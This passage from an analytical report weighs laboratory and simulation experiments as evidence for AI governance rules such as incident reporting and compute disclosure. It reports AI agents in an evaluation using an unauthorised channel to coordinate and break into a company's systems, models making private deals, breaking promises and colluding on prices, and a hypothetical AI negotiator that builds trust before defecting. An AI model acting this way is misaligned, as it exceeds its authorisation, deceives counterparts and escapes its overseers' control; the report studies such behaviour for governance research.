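A few years later, Congress imposed a disclosure rule on the railways themselves. Since 1980 they had been free to sign confidential contracts with grain shippers, and small shippers complained that large ones got better terms. A 1986 law required the railways to disclose each contract's shipper, route, duration and volume, and the base rate that would apply without a contract. The rate the shipper actually paid stayed confidential unless another shipper met certain conditions and petitioned to see it. The rules took effect in January 1987.

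Ruppel and Fuller (1992), in *Information Impacts and Determinants of Information Selection*, studied this kind of disclosure with twelve groups of six students at Texas A&M University. Each group had three buyers and three sellers, who negotiated prices and quantities by telephone. One buyer and one seller in each group controlled half of their side of the market. After a period of trading, four groups received no information about earlier deals, each member of four other groups could ask about two deals, and everyone in the remaining four groups received a list of every deal. All the groups then traded again with the same supply and demand.

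Full disclosure was associated with prices about 3 to 4 cents higher, on an average of 79 cents. The difference was not statistically significant, though the paper's abstract reports it as "some increase". The analysis also counted traders in the same group as separate observations. Partial disclosure, the treatment closer to what the law made public, had no detectable effect on prices.

Ruppel and Fuller cite their own earlier statistical study, which found that actual rail rates in the Great Plains rose slightly after the law. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Effects of Disclosure Requirements on Railroad Grain Transportation Contracts* (1992), which relies largely on interviews with railways and shippers, helps to explain why. Railways worried that any shipper who learned of a special deal would demand the same terms, so some returned to published tariffs and others signed contracts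 with the companies receiving the grain instead of those sending it. Contract rates had usually been lower than tariffs, so the move to tariffs pushed average rates up. Small shippers did benefit in that their rates became more competitive with those of large shippers.

*Determinants of Wheat Transportation Rates for Pacific Northwest Shippers* (McMullen, 1991) reports that railways and shippers filed 2,932 new grain contracts in 1986 but only 1,695 in 1988, a fall of 42%. Rail contracts for other goods rose by 12.5% over the same period, which suggests the grain rule was a cause. But a shortage of grain cars in the late 1980s also made railways less willing to guarantee capacity and rates. McMullen compared 60 grain elevators in February 1989 and found no sign that those with rail contracts paid less for transport. Disclosure may have ended the discounts, or shippers may have begun to use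 contracts to secure scarce cars.

It is not even certain that railroads moved less grain under contract. Ruppel and Fuller cite industry figures showing that the share of rail grain moving under contract fell from 63% to 40% between 1986 and 1988. The Federal Railroad Administration's report found no evidence that the amount had declined. Both can be right only if total rail grain traffic grew by more than half in those two years.

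This is the closest known case of an industry's rates moving in a different direction from the results of a disclosure experiment. It is not clearly a failed prediction, because Ruppel and Fuller published their results five years after the rule took effect and were not making a forecast. Rising exports, higher costs and the car shortage could also explain the increase in rates.

However, the experiment shows how a laboratory test can miss an industry's main response. Its sellers could only make private deals by telephone, whereas several railways gave up private deals and published one tariff for everybody. The large traders also did badly. The large seller earned 82% of the profit expected in an efficient market, and the small sellers earned 95%. Because size was a handicap in this laboratory market, the experiment is a doubtful guide to an industry in which people fear the power of large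 firms.

### Four producers and the price of lead additives

The same method entered a legal dispute when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, took action against the four producers of lead additives for petrol. It accused them of keeping prices high through four practices:

- They quoted prices that included delivery, which prevented hidden discounts in the form of cheap transport.
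- They promised each customer that no other customer was paying less.
- They automatically matched a competitor's lower price.
- They gave 30 days' notice of price increases.

Advance notice let a producer propose a price increase at little risk. If it announced the increase 40 days ahead, its rivals had ten days to announce the same one. If they did not, it withdrew its own, so either all the producers raised prices or none did.

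The producers replied that the practices could not have made a difference, because prices would have been high anyway in an industry with so few sellers. Grether and Plott (1984), in *The Effects of Market Practices in Oligopolistic Markets*, tested that reply. They built laboratory markets with the same number of suppliers as the industry and similar market shares and spare capacity, then varied the practices. Plott was a consultant to the FTC on the case, and he and Grether designed the experiment with cross-examination in mind. They recruited mostly employed adults rather than students, and preferred people with a background in engineering or some connection to the oil industry. In some sessions, the person running the experiment did not know the subjects' costs and values.

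The practices had a substantial effect on prices in the experiment. This was strong evidence against the claim that they could make no difference in such a concentrated industry. It was weaker evidence that they had raised prices in the real industry, because that depended on how closely the four companies had followed the practices.

The government had prepared the experiment as rebuttal testimony but did not use it, because it expected to win anyway and preferred not to introduce a new kind of evidence in court. The government won the first round, but the producers won on appeal. Since the experiment played no part in the case, the appeal is not evidence of whether the experiment was right. No experiment could have settled the whole dispute, because a practice that can raise prices may still be legal.

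At a seminar after the trial, the defence lawyers asked whether the real industry was best matched by the version of the experiment in which the practices were poorly enforced. Prices in that version ended up only slightly above the competitive level. The lawyers had some grounds for asking, because two of the four producers competed by offering discounts between 1974 and 1979, according to Quimbee's *Ethyl Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission*, a legal summary of the appeal. Plott accepts that the experiment should have included the exceptions found in the real industry. He guesses that they would not have changed the results, but he did not test this.

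AI developers could use the same kind of notice to coordinate a pause. A developer would announce that it will delay a model in 40 days if its rivals announce similar delays within ten days, and it would lose little if they refused. The Ethyl experiment offers some reason to think such notices help rivals act together, but it was about prices rather than delays.

### What auction experiments decided

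Auctions are easier to test because the experimenter can use almost the same rules as the government. In 2007, ten northeastern states were preparing the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a programme that limits carbon dioxide emissions from power plants. Each plant needs an allowance for every ton it emits, and the states had to decide how to sell the allowances. Holt, Shobe and colleagues reviewed earlier research and ran experiments on the most likely designs, including sealed-bid auctions and auctions in which the price rises in steps (*Auction Design for Selling CO2 Emission Allowances*, 2007).

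The experiments were only part of a longer process. ISO New England and the New York Independent System Operator (2007), which run the region's electricity grids, sent comments on the recommended design. Holt and colleagues replied to comments in April 2008 and included new findings. On the day of the first auction, the University of Virginia reported that testing had let the researchers find flaws in the designs long before anyone sold real permits worth millions. The states' initial design was "largely consistent" with the recommendations, according to Resources for the Future's *How Should Emissions Allowance Auctions Be Designed*. That research institute had helped produce those recommendations, so its assessment is not independent.

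Politicians had already made the larger decisions about whether to limit emissions and how tightly. All ten states had agreed to auction at least 25% of the allowances, and by the time Holt and colleagues presented their work in February 2008, six had said they would auction everything. The Maryland Department of the Environment (2008) lists what the states wanted from an auction, including protection for consumers, limited price swings and little room for manipulation. Theory suggested which kinds of auction might achieve this, and the experiments compared them and exposed practical problems.

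The experiments could not forecast the price of allowances, because an experimenter decides what an allowance is worth to each subject, while in the real auction its worth depended on the cap, the demand for electricity and the cost of fuel. Before the first sale, Shobe expected allowances to sell for anywhere between $2 and $7 each.

Confirming that the states chose the best auction is also difficult. Experimenters can calculate an auction's efficiency because they know what every bidder would be willing to pay, while a government sees only the bids. It can tell whether an auction ran smoothly and sold its allowances, but not what would have happened under another design.

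Until the 1980s, committees of airlines allocated landing slots at four crowded American airports by unanimous agreement. In a 1979 study for the Civil Aeronautics Board, Plott and two colleagues reproduced these committees with paid subjects. Efficient airlines that should have grown usually shrank, and inefficient ones that should have left the airport never did. Results also depended heavily on what would happen if the committee failed to agree. A market for slots dealt with these problems better.

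The Board accepted the recommendation, but the Federal Aviation Administration opposed it. The real committees were deadlocking by 1982, and a rule creating a market took effect in April 1986. It let airlines keep the slots they already held and provided for auctions of new capacity only. The experiments had supported a market, but they had no bearing on whether airlines deserved to keep their existing slots for free.

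### Why auctions carry over more easily

A government that auctions allowances can adopt the rules it tested almost word for word. It can also enforce them, because its software can reject invalid bids and nobody receives an allowance without winning one. Bidders have few choices, mainly how many allowances to bid for and at what price.

Companies still find ways round rules. In US radio spectrum auctions, some bidders used the last three digits of their bids to identify themselves or to threaten retaliation in a particular market. In 1997, the Federal Communications Commission sought to fine one company, Mercury PCS, $650,000 for this. Companies with many more choices than these bidders had will probably find many more ways round a rule.

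The table applies the same conditions to the other cases and to the two proposals for AI developers. The last two rows are based on reasoning, not experiments.

| Rule | Did or would the industry use the tested rule? | Can someone enforce it? | How many ways can companies respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon auction | Largely | Yes, the seller controls the allowances | Few |
| Barge rate filing | Government never adopted it | Only by finding secret discounts | Several |
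| Lead-additive practices | Yes, but less strictly | Only in part | Several, including discounts |
| Grain contract disclosure | Only roughly | Yes, for contracts that railways sign | Many, including not signing contracts |
| Incident reporting | Only if the law defines an incident clearly | Only if someone discovers hidden incidents | Many |
| Compute disclosure | Possibly, for a simple total | In part, from chips and electricity | Many |

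Incident reporting meets these conditions least well. In a game, the software detects every accident and can apply the reporting rule without error. In a company, somebody has to notice that a model has behaved dangerously and decide that the event counts as an incident. The company can also record fewer incidents by testing less, much as the railways avoided disclosure by signing fewer contracts.

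This could reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose that, without a duty to report, a developer finds 50% of its accidents and reports 30% of those it finds, so the regulator hears about 15% of them. Under the duty, the developer reports 80% of the accidents it finds, but it cuts back on testing and finds only 15%, so the regulator hears about 12%. An experiment in which the software announces every accident would show reporting rise from 30% to 80% but would not show the fall from 15% to 12%. The numbers are invented, but the railways' behaviour shows that companies change an activity to escape a duty attached to it.

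Compute disclosure fits somewhat better, because a regulator can check a reported total against a developer's equipment. But rivals who see the total might respond in several ways. A laboratory race with two buttons lets them speed up or slow down, but not hire a competitor's staff or shift their efforts into work that the total doesn't capture.

Smaller parts of these institutions may be easier to test. For example, an experimenter could test the rule that only members who report can read a shared body's reports, which software would enforce the same way in the laboratory and in the industry. The result would be better evidence of whether members report at all than of whether they report truthfully, since a developer could qualify with trivial reports.

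### The cases that people remember

The cases above come largely from economists who ran the experiments. Plott's survey covers ten projects in which he took part. He reports setbacks openly, but very few of the projects tested a prediction. In one, a flying club had made its decision before the experiment began. Two studies of consumer protection led to no recommendation. Work on a pricing system for a space station had barely started. Experiments on an auction for access to Westchester County Airport, north of New York City, uncovered problems at every stage and led to several redesigns, but the airlines settled their lawsuit and the auction never took place.

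The survey describes only one case in which an industry adopted a process tested in the laboratory and someone observed the results. After the air traffic controllers' strike of 1981, airlines needed a way to swap landing slots, and they adopted a system based on laboratory auctions. Plott, who had helped design the system as a consultant to one of the airlines, says it worked rather smoothly. That airline had practised beforehand.

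Selective reporting can make a mediocre method look good. If ten of twenty experiments predict correctly, and researchers publish eight of the successes but only two of the failures, the published success rate will be 80% instead of 50%. Publication also depends on things other than whether a prediction was correct. A government economist blocked the barge study because he feared public ridicule, and a leading journal rejected it before another accepted it. That study had impressed a senior official and still nearly went unpublished, so others with less welcome results may never have been published.

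Experiments run for opponents are particularly easy to leave out of the record. The Federal Aviation Administration paid another group to run its own tests of slot markets, hoping to contradict the 1979 results. Plott says these tests were too complicated to support any conclusion and lacked proper controls, which may be true, but he was a party to the dispute.

When an experiment stops a rule from being adopted, its prediction can't be checked against what the industry would have done under that rule. If the barge study was wrong and rate filing would have lowered prices, nobody could have found out, because the government never required it. If most of the tested proposals were abandoned, the record will therefore contain few visible failures, however good or bad the predictions were.

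Plott compares his experiments to practising the piano before a concert, and does not claim that they forecast what an industry will do. He argues that each policy decision is a unique event that calls for judgement. This is a reasonable defence of using experiments to find mistakes in an auction before money changes hands. It is much less help to a regulator deciding whether AI developers would slow down if they had to publish their compute, because this kind of practice is useful only if the experiment matches the situation the developers will face.

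## Can simulation games or language models replace paid subjects?

Subjects in a two-button laboratory race can't do most of what an AI developer can, and they usually know little about the industry. Researchers have tried two other kinds of player. In simulation games, people who know the field act as governments and companies and can attempt almost anything. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play the same game thousands of times at little cost. Both help with parts of the research, but experiments with paid subjects are a better measure of how people respond to a rule.

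### A role-playing game about the AI race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which four teams compete to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides how to allocate its research effort. A policy action can be anything the players think of, from a treaty to a cyberattack. Teams decide at the same time and may keep their decisions secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, partly by rolling dice.

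*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Five games, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about AI risk. The others usually had 8 to 12 players from AI companies, think tanks, insurers, universities and elsewhere. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

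Company teams spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves until near the end of the game. Teams regularly stole each other's research. In the few games where parties agreed to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply. Usually at least one party with substantial research capacity did not.

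No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Games often ended better when players had paused development earlier. In Silipo's patent race experiment, too, players found it harder to cooperate as the finish approached.

### What informed players add, and what is lost

Players in an open-ended game can come up with responses that a laboratory experiment does not allow. Some railways, for example, avoided disclosure by giving up private grain contracts, which was not an option in the matching experiment. In Intelligence Rising, players could get round a treaty by signing it and continuing the forbidden research in secret. American companies in the game sometimes agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for resources or favourable policy. Someone drafting a compute disclosure rule could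 ask informed players to get round it, then close the gaps the players found.

The game can't show whether a rule works, because nobody randomly assigned similar groups to play with and without it. For example, Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that company teams almost always raced when all research was public, whereas Gan's formal model predicts that publishing every finding would nearly stop a race. But company teams generally raced anyway, so without matched games in which research was secret, the observation is weak evidence about the effect of openness.

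If a rule cut the share of games that end in catastrophe from 60% to 40%, an experimenter would need about 97 games with the rule and 97 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Running that many games at the pace of the 43 games would take more than 17 years.

Players were also not paid based on performance. Someone who deploys dangerous AI in a game loses only the game, and may do it out of curiosity. The refusal to delay is therefore weak evidence of how companies would act, even though many players took AI risk seriously.

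The rules were not fixed either. Facilitators used their own judgement on questions such as how safe a system was, and they sometimes reached different answers. All three had helped design the game and co-wrote the analysis. They had record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory. Some of the patterns also follow from the design. The designers had companies outpace governments unless governments acted early, so it is not surprising that governments usually reacted too slowly.

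### Language models in every role

Language models can play under fixed rules as often as an experimenter likes. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) used them to study a game with a developer, a regulator, a user and the media. The developer chooses whether to build a safe product, and the regulator chooses whether to enforce the rules. The media either investigate or guess before recommending the product or warning against it, and the user decides whether to follow the media's advice.

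In one version, the media investigate the developer. The table applies the payoff formulas to invented numbers to show the developer's payoff when the user follows the media's advice. Adoption adds 4 to the developer's payoff, safety subtracts 1, a penalty subtracts 3, and the media's guesses are wrong half the time.

| Media and regulator | Safe product | Unsafe product |
|---|---|---|
| Media investigate, any regulator | 3 | 0 |
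| Media guess, regulator enforces | 1 | 0.5 |
| Media guess, regulator does not enforce | 1 | 2 |

If the media investigate, users avoid unsafe products, so the developer does better with a safe one even when the regulator does nothing. But investigating costs money, and it is worthwhile for the media only if it costs less than p(b + w), where b is the reputation they gain from a correct recommendation, w is the reputation they lose from a wrong one, and p is the probability that a guess is wrong. With b = 4, w = 2 and p = ½, that limit is 3.

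Balabanova and colleagues analysed the game with evolutionary game theory, then had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play it. The same model filled all four roles in each game, which lasted one round and allowed no communication. They report finding conditions, both in theory and in the simulations, under which effective regulation and trustworthy AI emerge.

The models' play matches the theory only broadly, and even a close match would be hard to interpret. The theory assumes that players learn over many games, but the models played only once. Their training data also probably included a good deal of game theory. A model that plays as the theory predicts may just be solving a textbook problem, which is weak evidence of what a company or a regulator would do.

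### Do models respond to incentives as people do?

A more direct test is to give models a game that people have already played. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with 112 people from an earlier experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger. One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The table shows how often second players cooperated after the first player cooperated, for three of the six sets of payoffs.

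| If the second player defects | If the second player cooperates | People who cooperated | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 for self, 10 for the other | 45 each | 15% | 90% |
| 90 for self, 10 for the other | 65 each | 31% | 98% |
| 80 for self, 20 for the other | 75 each | 50% | 98% |

People cooperated much more often when it cost them less, while GPT-4o cooperated almost every time. The model's failure to respond to payoffs is a more serious problem than a difference in the overall cooperation rate, because a fine works by changing payoffs. An experimenter who tested a fine on GPT-4o might conclude that it had no effect, only because the model was already cooperating.

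Lu and colleagues summarised the behaviour with a formula that includes "guilt", the value a player loses for each point of advantage over the other. They estimated it at 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. A follow-up paper, *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* by Chen, Hansen and Lu, gives 0.67 for the model. In the first row of the table, defecting puts a player 80 points ahead. With GPT-4o's guilt of 0.61, defecting is worth 90 − 0.61 × 80 = 41.2, less than the 45 from cooperating, so the model would cooperate. With people's guilt of 0.24, defecting is worth 70.8, so the average person would defect. In the third row, the average person would also cooperate, because defecting is worth 65.6 and cooperating 75. These calculations omit the formula's other, smaller terms.

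GPT-4o's choices also matched poorly with its predictions about others. As second player, it cooperated 98% of the time after the first player had cooperated, but predicted that only 67% of others would do the same. People cooperated 31% of the time and predicted that 28% of others would.

Newer models do not always behave more like people. Lu and colleagues also tested o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models built for step-by-step reasoning. Their cooperation fell to nearly zero in every role except accepting offers in a bargaining game. This result is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' report that other leading models showed patterns similar to GPT-4o's.

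Models from different companies differ just as widely. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five identical models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Without communication or a manager, Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed something in 100% of its decisions, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96%, DeepSeek V3 in 64%, Grok 3 in 16% and Qwen Plus in 0%. An experimenter's choice of which model to substitute for people would therefore largely determine the result.

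Lu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be purely self-interested, or to balance self-interest with considering what would happen if everyone acted the same way. According to Chen and colleagues, these instructions shifted its average behaviour modestly but did not make it sensitive to payoffs.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on selected examples, worked better. A few hundred worked examples produced one version of GPT-4o that largely pursued its own payoff and another that also gave weight to the moral rule. Both matched their choices to their beliefs more consistently than the original did. But the examples came from formulas, so the training moved the model towards two theoretical types of player rather than towards the 112 people, and did not make it a substitute for a human subject.

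Running more sessions doesn't help either, because they all sample the same model. Five thousand sessions with GPT-4o would give a more precise estimate of its average behavior than fifty, but wouldn't bring that average any closer to what people do.

### Playing with an AI, or with people who may be using one

A model can also be a player in an experiment with people. This matters if AI developers start letting AI systems negotiate with rivals or advise on strategy. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as their partner. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another, as in the earlier example with developers A and B.

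| Partner and communication | Rounds in which people cooperated |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, one chat before the game | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% |
| Person, chat before every round | About 8 points lower than with the AI |

One conversation was enough, probably because GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first. The difference between human and AI partners was only marginally significant overall and had faded by the last three games. Human pairs could always chat before every round, so the experiment can't show whether conversation matters more with an AI than with a person.

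People seem to have been less guarded with the AI. With a human partner, the most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move, which best fitted 40% of players. With an AI partner and the same chances to talk, nobody's play fitted that strategy best, and 40% seemed to cooperate whatever their partner did. Anwar and Georgalos caution that partners rarely defected, so these players might have stopped cooperating after a betrayal. If the difference is real, a developer could exploit it by having its AI build a rival's trust over months of routine dealings, then defect when the prize was within reach. GPT-5.2 did not do this, but a company could instruct its negotiator to win.

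Simply suspecting that others use AI may have the opposite effect. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) reports an online experiment from Bonn with 241 people in groups of four. The main comparison was between two sets of participants who were not allowed to use AI. One set knew that the ban applied to their whole group, and the other knew that some members might be consulting AI.

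In a public goods game, people contributed on average 9.53 of their 20 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might use it, a fall of 22%. The evidence is modest, because the p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. About the same share of people in both conditions gave more when others gave more, but they responded less strongly to others' contributions when others might use AI.

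The second game resembled a joint pause in which the least careful developer determines how safe everyone is. Each of four players divided 20 hours between a private project, which paid 1 coin an hour, and a shared one, which paid every member 1.6 coins for each hour given by whoever gave least. If all four gave 20 hours, each earned 32 coins. If one gave nothing, anyone who had given 20 earned nothing. When others might use AI, the average contribution fell 18%, from 12.62 hours to 10.4. Atella-Suri and Kube had expected it to rise, because good advice should favor full effort, from which everyone gains. People also felt more distant from group members who might be using AI.

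The advice AI would actually have given depended on the product. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots for advice on the public goods game 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 cases. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 cases and everything in 54. If developers relied on such advice, their willingness to cooperate could depend on which chatbot they used, and a rival would not know which one.

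These effects may not be the same size for companies, but they suggest testing how rivals would react to a rule requiring developers to reveal when an AI system is negotiating or advising. The rule might reassure rivals or make them more suspicious.

### When AI agents are the subjects

All the objections to replacing people with models assume that people make the decisions. If AI agents make them, the models are the right subjects. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes experiments in which matched populations of AI agents work under different rules. He opens with an event from July 2026. About 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation were supposed to work separately but found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

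Törnberg's main example is scientific publishing. One group of research agents might have to review other agents' papers before submitting their own, while a matched group reviews voluntarily. The experimenter would measure research quality and whether the agents stayed within their instructions, since a rule could improve one and harm the other. Törnberg has no results yet, and he runs the journal he uses as an illustration.

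Törnberg also warns that institutions designed for people may not work for agents. A person who cheats carries a bad reputation into the next deal, but an operator can delete an agent with a bad reputation and start a new one. He therefore wants accountability to rest with identifiable people or organisations. An experiment on incident reporting by agents could test this by letting operators replace agents in one treatment and not in another.

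Seyedin and colleagues already came close to this programme by adding institutions to groups of agents one at a time. Grok 3 contributed in 16% of decisions without a manager and in all of them with a manager who could punish or reward. But only the groups with a manager could communicate. In a separate comparison without any manager, communication alone raised Grok's figure from 4.5% to 95%, so punishment may have added very little.

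Baseline results also differed between experiments. Gemini contributed in 96% of decisions in one experiment and 55.5% in another, although both used identical models with no manager and no communication. Each condition had only five runs. Cooperation was also defined loosely, as any contribution above zero, so Claude scored 100% while giving an average of 10 tokens out of 20.

Seyedin and colleagues also report that most models began to offer private deals to win or keep the manager's job when it came with a salary, and that most broke more promises when punishment was anonymous. An AI system that behaves well under one set of rules may behave differently after a small change, so an experimenter should test the exact rules and the exact model that a company will use. Chen and colleagues similarly think certification should lapse when the model, its instructions, its tools or its field of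 use changes.

Cooperation between agents isn't always desirable either. Lu and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o set prices in a simulated market, with instructions that implicitly encouraged collusion, and prices approached the monopoly level. The risk that a joint pause turns into a cartel therefore applies to agents too.

### Choosing a method for the task

Language models are already cheap enough to use for testing instructions before paying human subjects. A model asked to check the rules might have caught the wrong average race length in the AI race experiment's instructions. A reasoning model could also search a fixed game for strategies the experimenter overlooked, such as a late switch to Unsafe. But people may misunderstand instructions that a model understands, so a small trial with people is still necessary.

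| Task | Informed players in a simulation game | Language models | Paid subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding ways round a rule | Well suited, since players can invent actions | Useful within a fixed game | Limited to the choices on offer |
| Trying out instructions | Too slow and expensive | Useful for a first check | Needed for the final check |
| Estimating a rule's effect on people | Unsuitable without matched groups | Unreliable so far | Well suited |
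| Estimating a rule's effect on AI agents | Unsuitable | Necessary, using the model a company will deploy | Needed only where people work with the agents |

Researchers could give a language model a larger role if it correctly predicted differences between treatments that were not in its training data. Barrett and Dannenberg's climate game would be a poor test because the training data may already include its results. Unpublished experiments would be a better test. Researchers would record the model's predictions first and then compare them with what people did, including in treatments where the rule made cooperation worse.

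## What would an adequate experiment look like?

Teesside University's project planned to run the kind of experiment that is still missing, putting paid subjects into an AI race to test penalties for unsafe behaviour, rewards for safe behaviour, and safety agreements. The project began on 31 May 2023, and the university still lists it as active. An earlier Teesside grant, from 2018 to 2021, funded theoretical work on the same kinds of incentives.

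No results on penalties, rewards or agreements seem to have appeared by October 2026. The project's page lists one publication, *Both eyes open* (2024), an article by Bova, Di Stefano and Han about incentives for auditors. The same grant helped fund the AI race experiment, which varied only private risk. Fernández Domingos and Han propose testing transparency, commitment, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdown next. Until someone runs such experiments, predictions such as Han and colleagues' claim that rewards can make development safer without over-regulation are based only on formal models.

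The design worked through below tests incident reporting and compute disclosure. It is an illustration with invented payoffs, and nobody has run it.

### Four firms and one shared danger

Four players each run a firm. In every round, each firm starts with 100 units and chooses Safe or Unsafe without seeing what the others choose. Each Unsafe choice earns the firm 12 units, which represent the value of releasing a product sooner. It also adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which all four firms lose their 100 units. The 12 units go into a separate account, which the firm keeps even if there is a disaster.

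One Unsafe move therefore carries an expected loss of 5 units (5% of 100) for the player who makes it and 20 for the whole group. Because the move also earns the player 12 units, the player gains an expected 7 overall and the group loses 8.

| Rivals who choose Unsafe | Player's expected units from Safe | Player's expected units from Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 107 |
| 1 | 95 | 102 |
| 2 | 90 | 97 |
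| 3 | 85 | 92 |

Choosing Unsafe pays 7 more than choosing Safe in every row, so a selfish player in a single round always chooses it. But each firm's expected payoff is lower when all four choose Unsafe (92) than when all four choose Safe (100), which makes this a social dilemma.

After each round, the race has a 90% chance of continuing, and the experimenter pays players only for the last round. Any round could be the paid one, so players have a reason to care how rivals will treat them later. To get enough decisions from every group, the software announces whether the race has stopped, and in which round, only after everyone has played ten rounds. If it hasn't stopped, they keep playing. The main measure is the share of Unsafe moves in those first ten rounds.

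The winner gets no prize in this game, because in the AI race experiment being half a step ahead was worth so much that little else could matter, and a rule tested under those conditions could have almost no effect. Without a prize, however, nobody is ahead or behind, so the experiment can test compute disclosure as a way to expose carelessness but not as a way to reveal who is leading. Testing the latter would require adding hidden head starts.

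### Switching on incident reporting

One firm has an incident in every round. The software picks it by lottery, and an Unsafe firm has three tickets where a Safe firm has one. The flaw behind the incident costs every firm 3 units, which come out of the separate account. (The account starts with 10 units, so nobody can end up in debt.)

When the reporting rule is on, the firm that had the incident may warn the other three. A report lowers the sender's payoff by 4 but spares each rival a loss of 3, a net gain of 5 for the group, so the decision to report is a second dilemma within the first.

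When rivals receive no report, they know that a firm has hidden an incident, but not which firm. This may be enough to keep firms reporting. If all four firms always report and make the same choices, each pays 4 units a quarter of the time and saves 3 the rest of the time, for an average gain of 1.25 a round. A firm that hides one incident saves 4 units, but if the others then stop reporting for good, it loses an expected 11.25 units over the following rounds.

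Honest reporting also makes Unsafe moves less tempting. A firm that chooses Unsafe while the other three choose Safe has the incident half of the time, compared with a quarter if it also chooses Safe. It loses 7 units per incident, 4 for reporting it and 3 that a rival's warning would have saved. This reduces the advantage of choosing Unsafe from 7 units to 5.25 but doesn't eliminate it.

A firm that reports an incident gives the other players evidence that it is Unsafe. If two firms are Safe and two are Unsafe, the firm with the incident is Unsafe 75% of the time. If players retaliate against whoever reports, they will soon learn not to report incidents.

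### Switching on compute disclosure

Each firm's compute is either high or low in each round. It is high after 70% of Unsafe moves but only 10% of Safe ones, so a high figure suggests that the firm chose Unsafe but doesn't prove it. Rivals see the figures only when the disclosure rule is on, but every firm types in its figure in all treatments so that the amount of typing stays the same.

Firms may lie about their compute. The software checks half of the reported figures at random and publishes the true values for those. If every firm with high compute reports low compute, an Unsafe firm still shows up as high 35% of the time and a Safe firm 5% of the time.

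Suppose the three rivals respond to a high figure by all playing Unsafe in the next round. The firm then loses 15 units, or 13.5 after allowing for the chance that the race has stopped. When figures are honest, playing Unsafe raises the chance of a high figure by 60 percentage points, so the expected punishment is 8.1 units, more than the 7 the firm gains from the move. When everyone lies, the expected punishment falls to about 4 units, and rivals would have to retaliate for two rounds to raise it above the gain, to 7.7.

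These calculations make the rule look better than it is. Even if all four firms are Safe and honest, at least one shows a high figure in 34% of rounds. A group that retaliates every time will often punish a careful firm, and the retaliators' own figures will then look bad too. Disclosure could cause more conflicts than it prevents, which is a major reason to test it on people.

### How many people would it take?

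The experimenter first has to decide how small an effect is worth finding. Half a standard deviation is a reasonable choice here. The effect sizes published by Fernández Domingos and Han imply that individuals' shares of Unsafe moves had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. Averages for groups of four would have a standard deviation of about 12 points if players ignored each other, and 24 if the players in each group ended up behaving alike. Assuming 20 points is fairly cautious, and makes the smallest effect worth finding 10 points.

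The experimenter also wants an 80% chance of detecting such an effect at the 5% significance level, both of which are common benchmarks according to guidelines from Wharton (2021), the University of Pennsylvania's business school. The number of independent groups on each side of a comparison is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. With d at 0.5, n is about 63.

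Each rule is on in half of the groups and off in the other half, so both comparisons can use the same groups. Each comparison needs 63 groups per side, or 126 in total. Rounding up to 128 gives 32 groups in each of the four treatments, or 512 people. Halving the significance level to account for the two tests would raise the total to about 620 people.

A third rule, such as a fine, could be added without adding groups. There would be eight treatments of 16 groups, and each rule would still be on in 64 groups and off in 64. If the software caught one Unsafe move in four, a fine of more than 28 units would, on average, outweigh the gain of 7. Teesside's rewards and agreements could be added in the same way, although more rules mean longer instructions and more confused players.

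An experiment with 512 people can't show how the two rules affect each other. Compute disclosure might make reporting work better, or it might make firms so suspicious that nobody reports. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it is much harder to measure than the average effect of one rule. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, shows that with N groups and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is 2σ/√N for the average effect and 4σ/√N for the interaction. Here, those are about 3.5 and 7.1 points.

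| Fall in Unsafe play from reporting, without disclosure | With disclosure | Average effect | Interaction | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0 points | 10 | 20 | About 500 |
| 15 points | 5 points | 10 | 10 | About 2,000 |
| 12.5 points | 7.5 points | 10 | 5 | About 8,000 |

So the basic experiment would detect it if disclosure eliminated the benefit of reporting, but probably not if disclosure halved that benefit. Running it anyway and hoping for a significant interaction is a bad plan. In the last row, an experiment with 512 people would produce a significant interaction only about 10% of the time, and according to the post, those significant results would overstate the true effect more than threefold on average.

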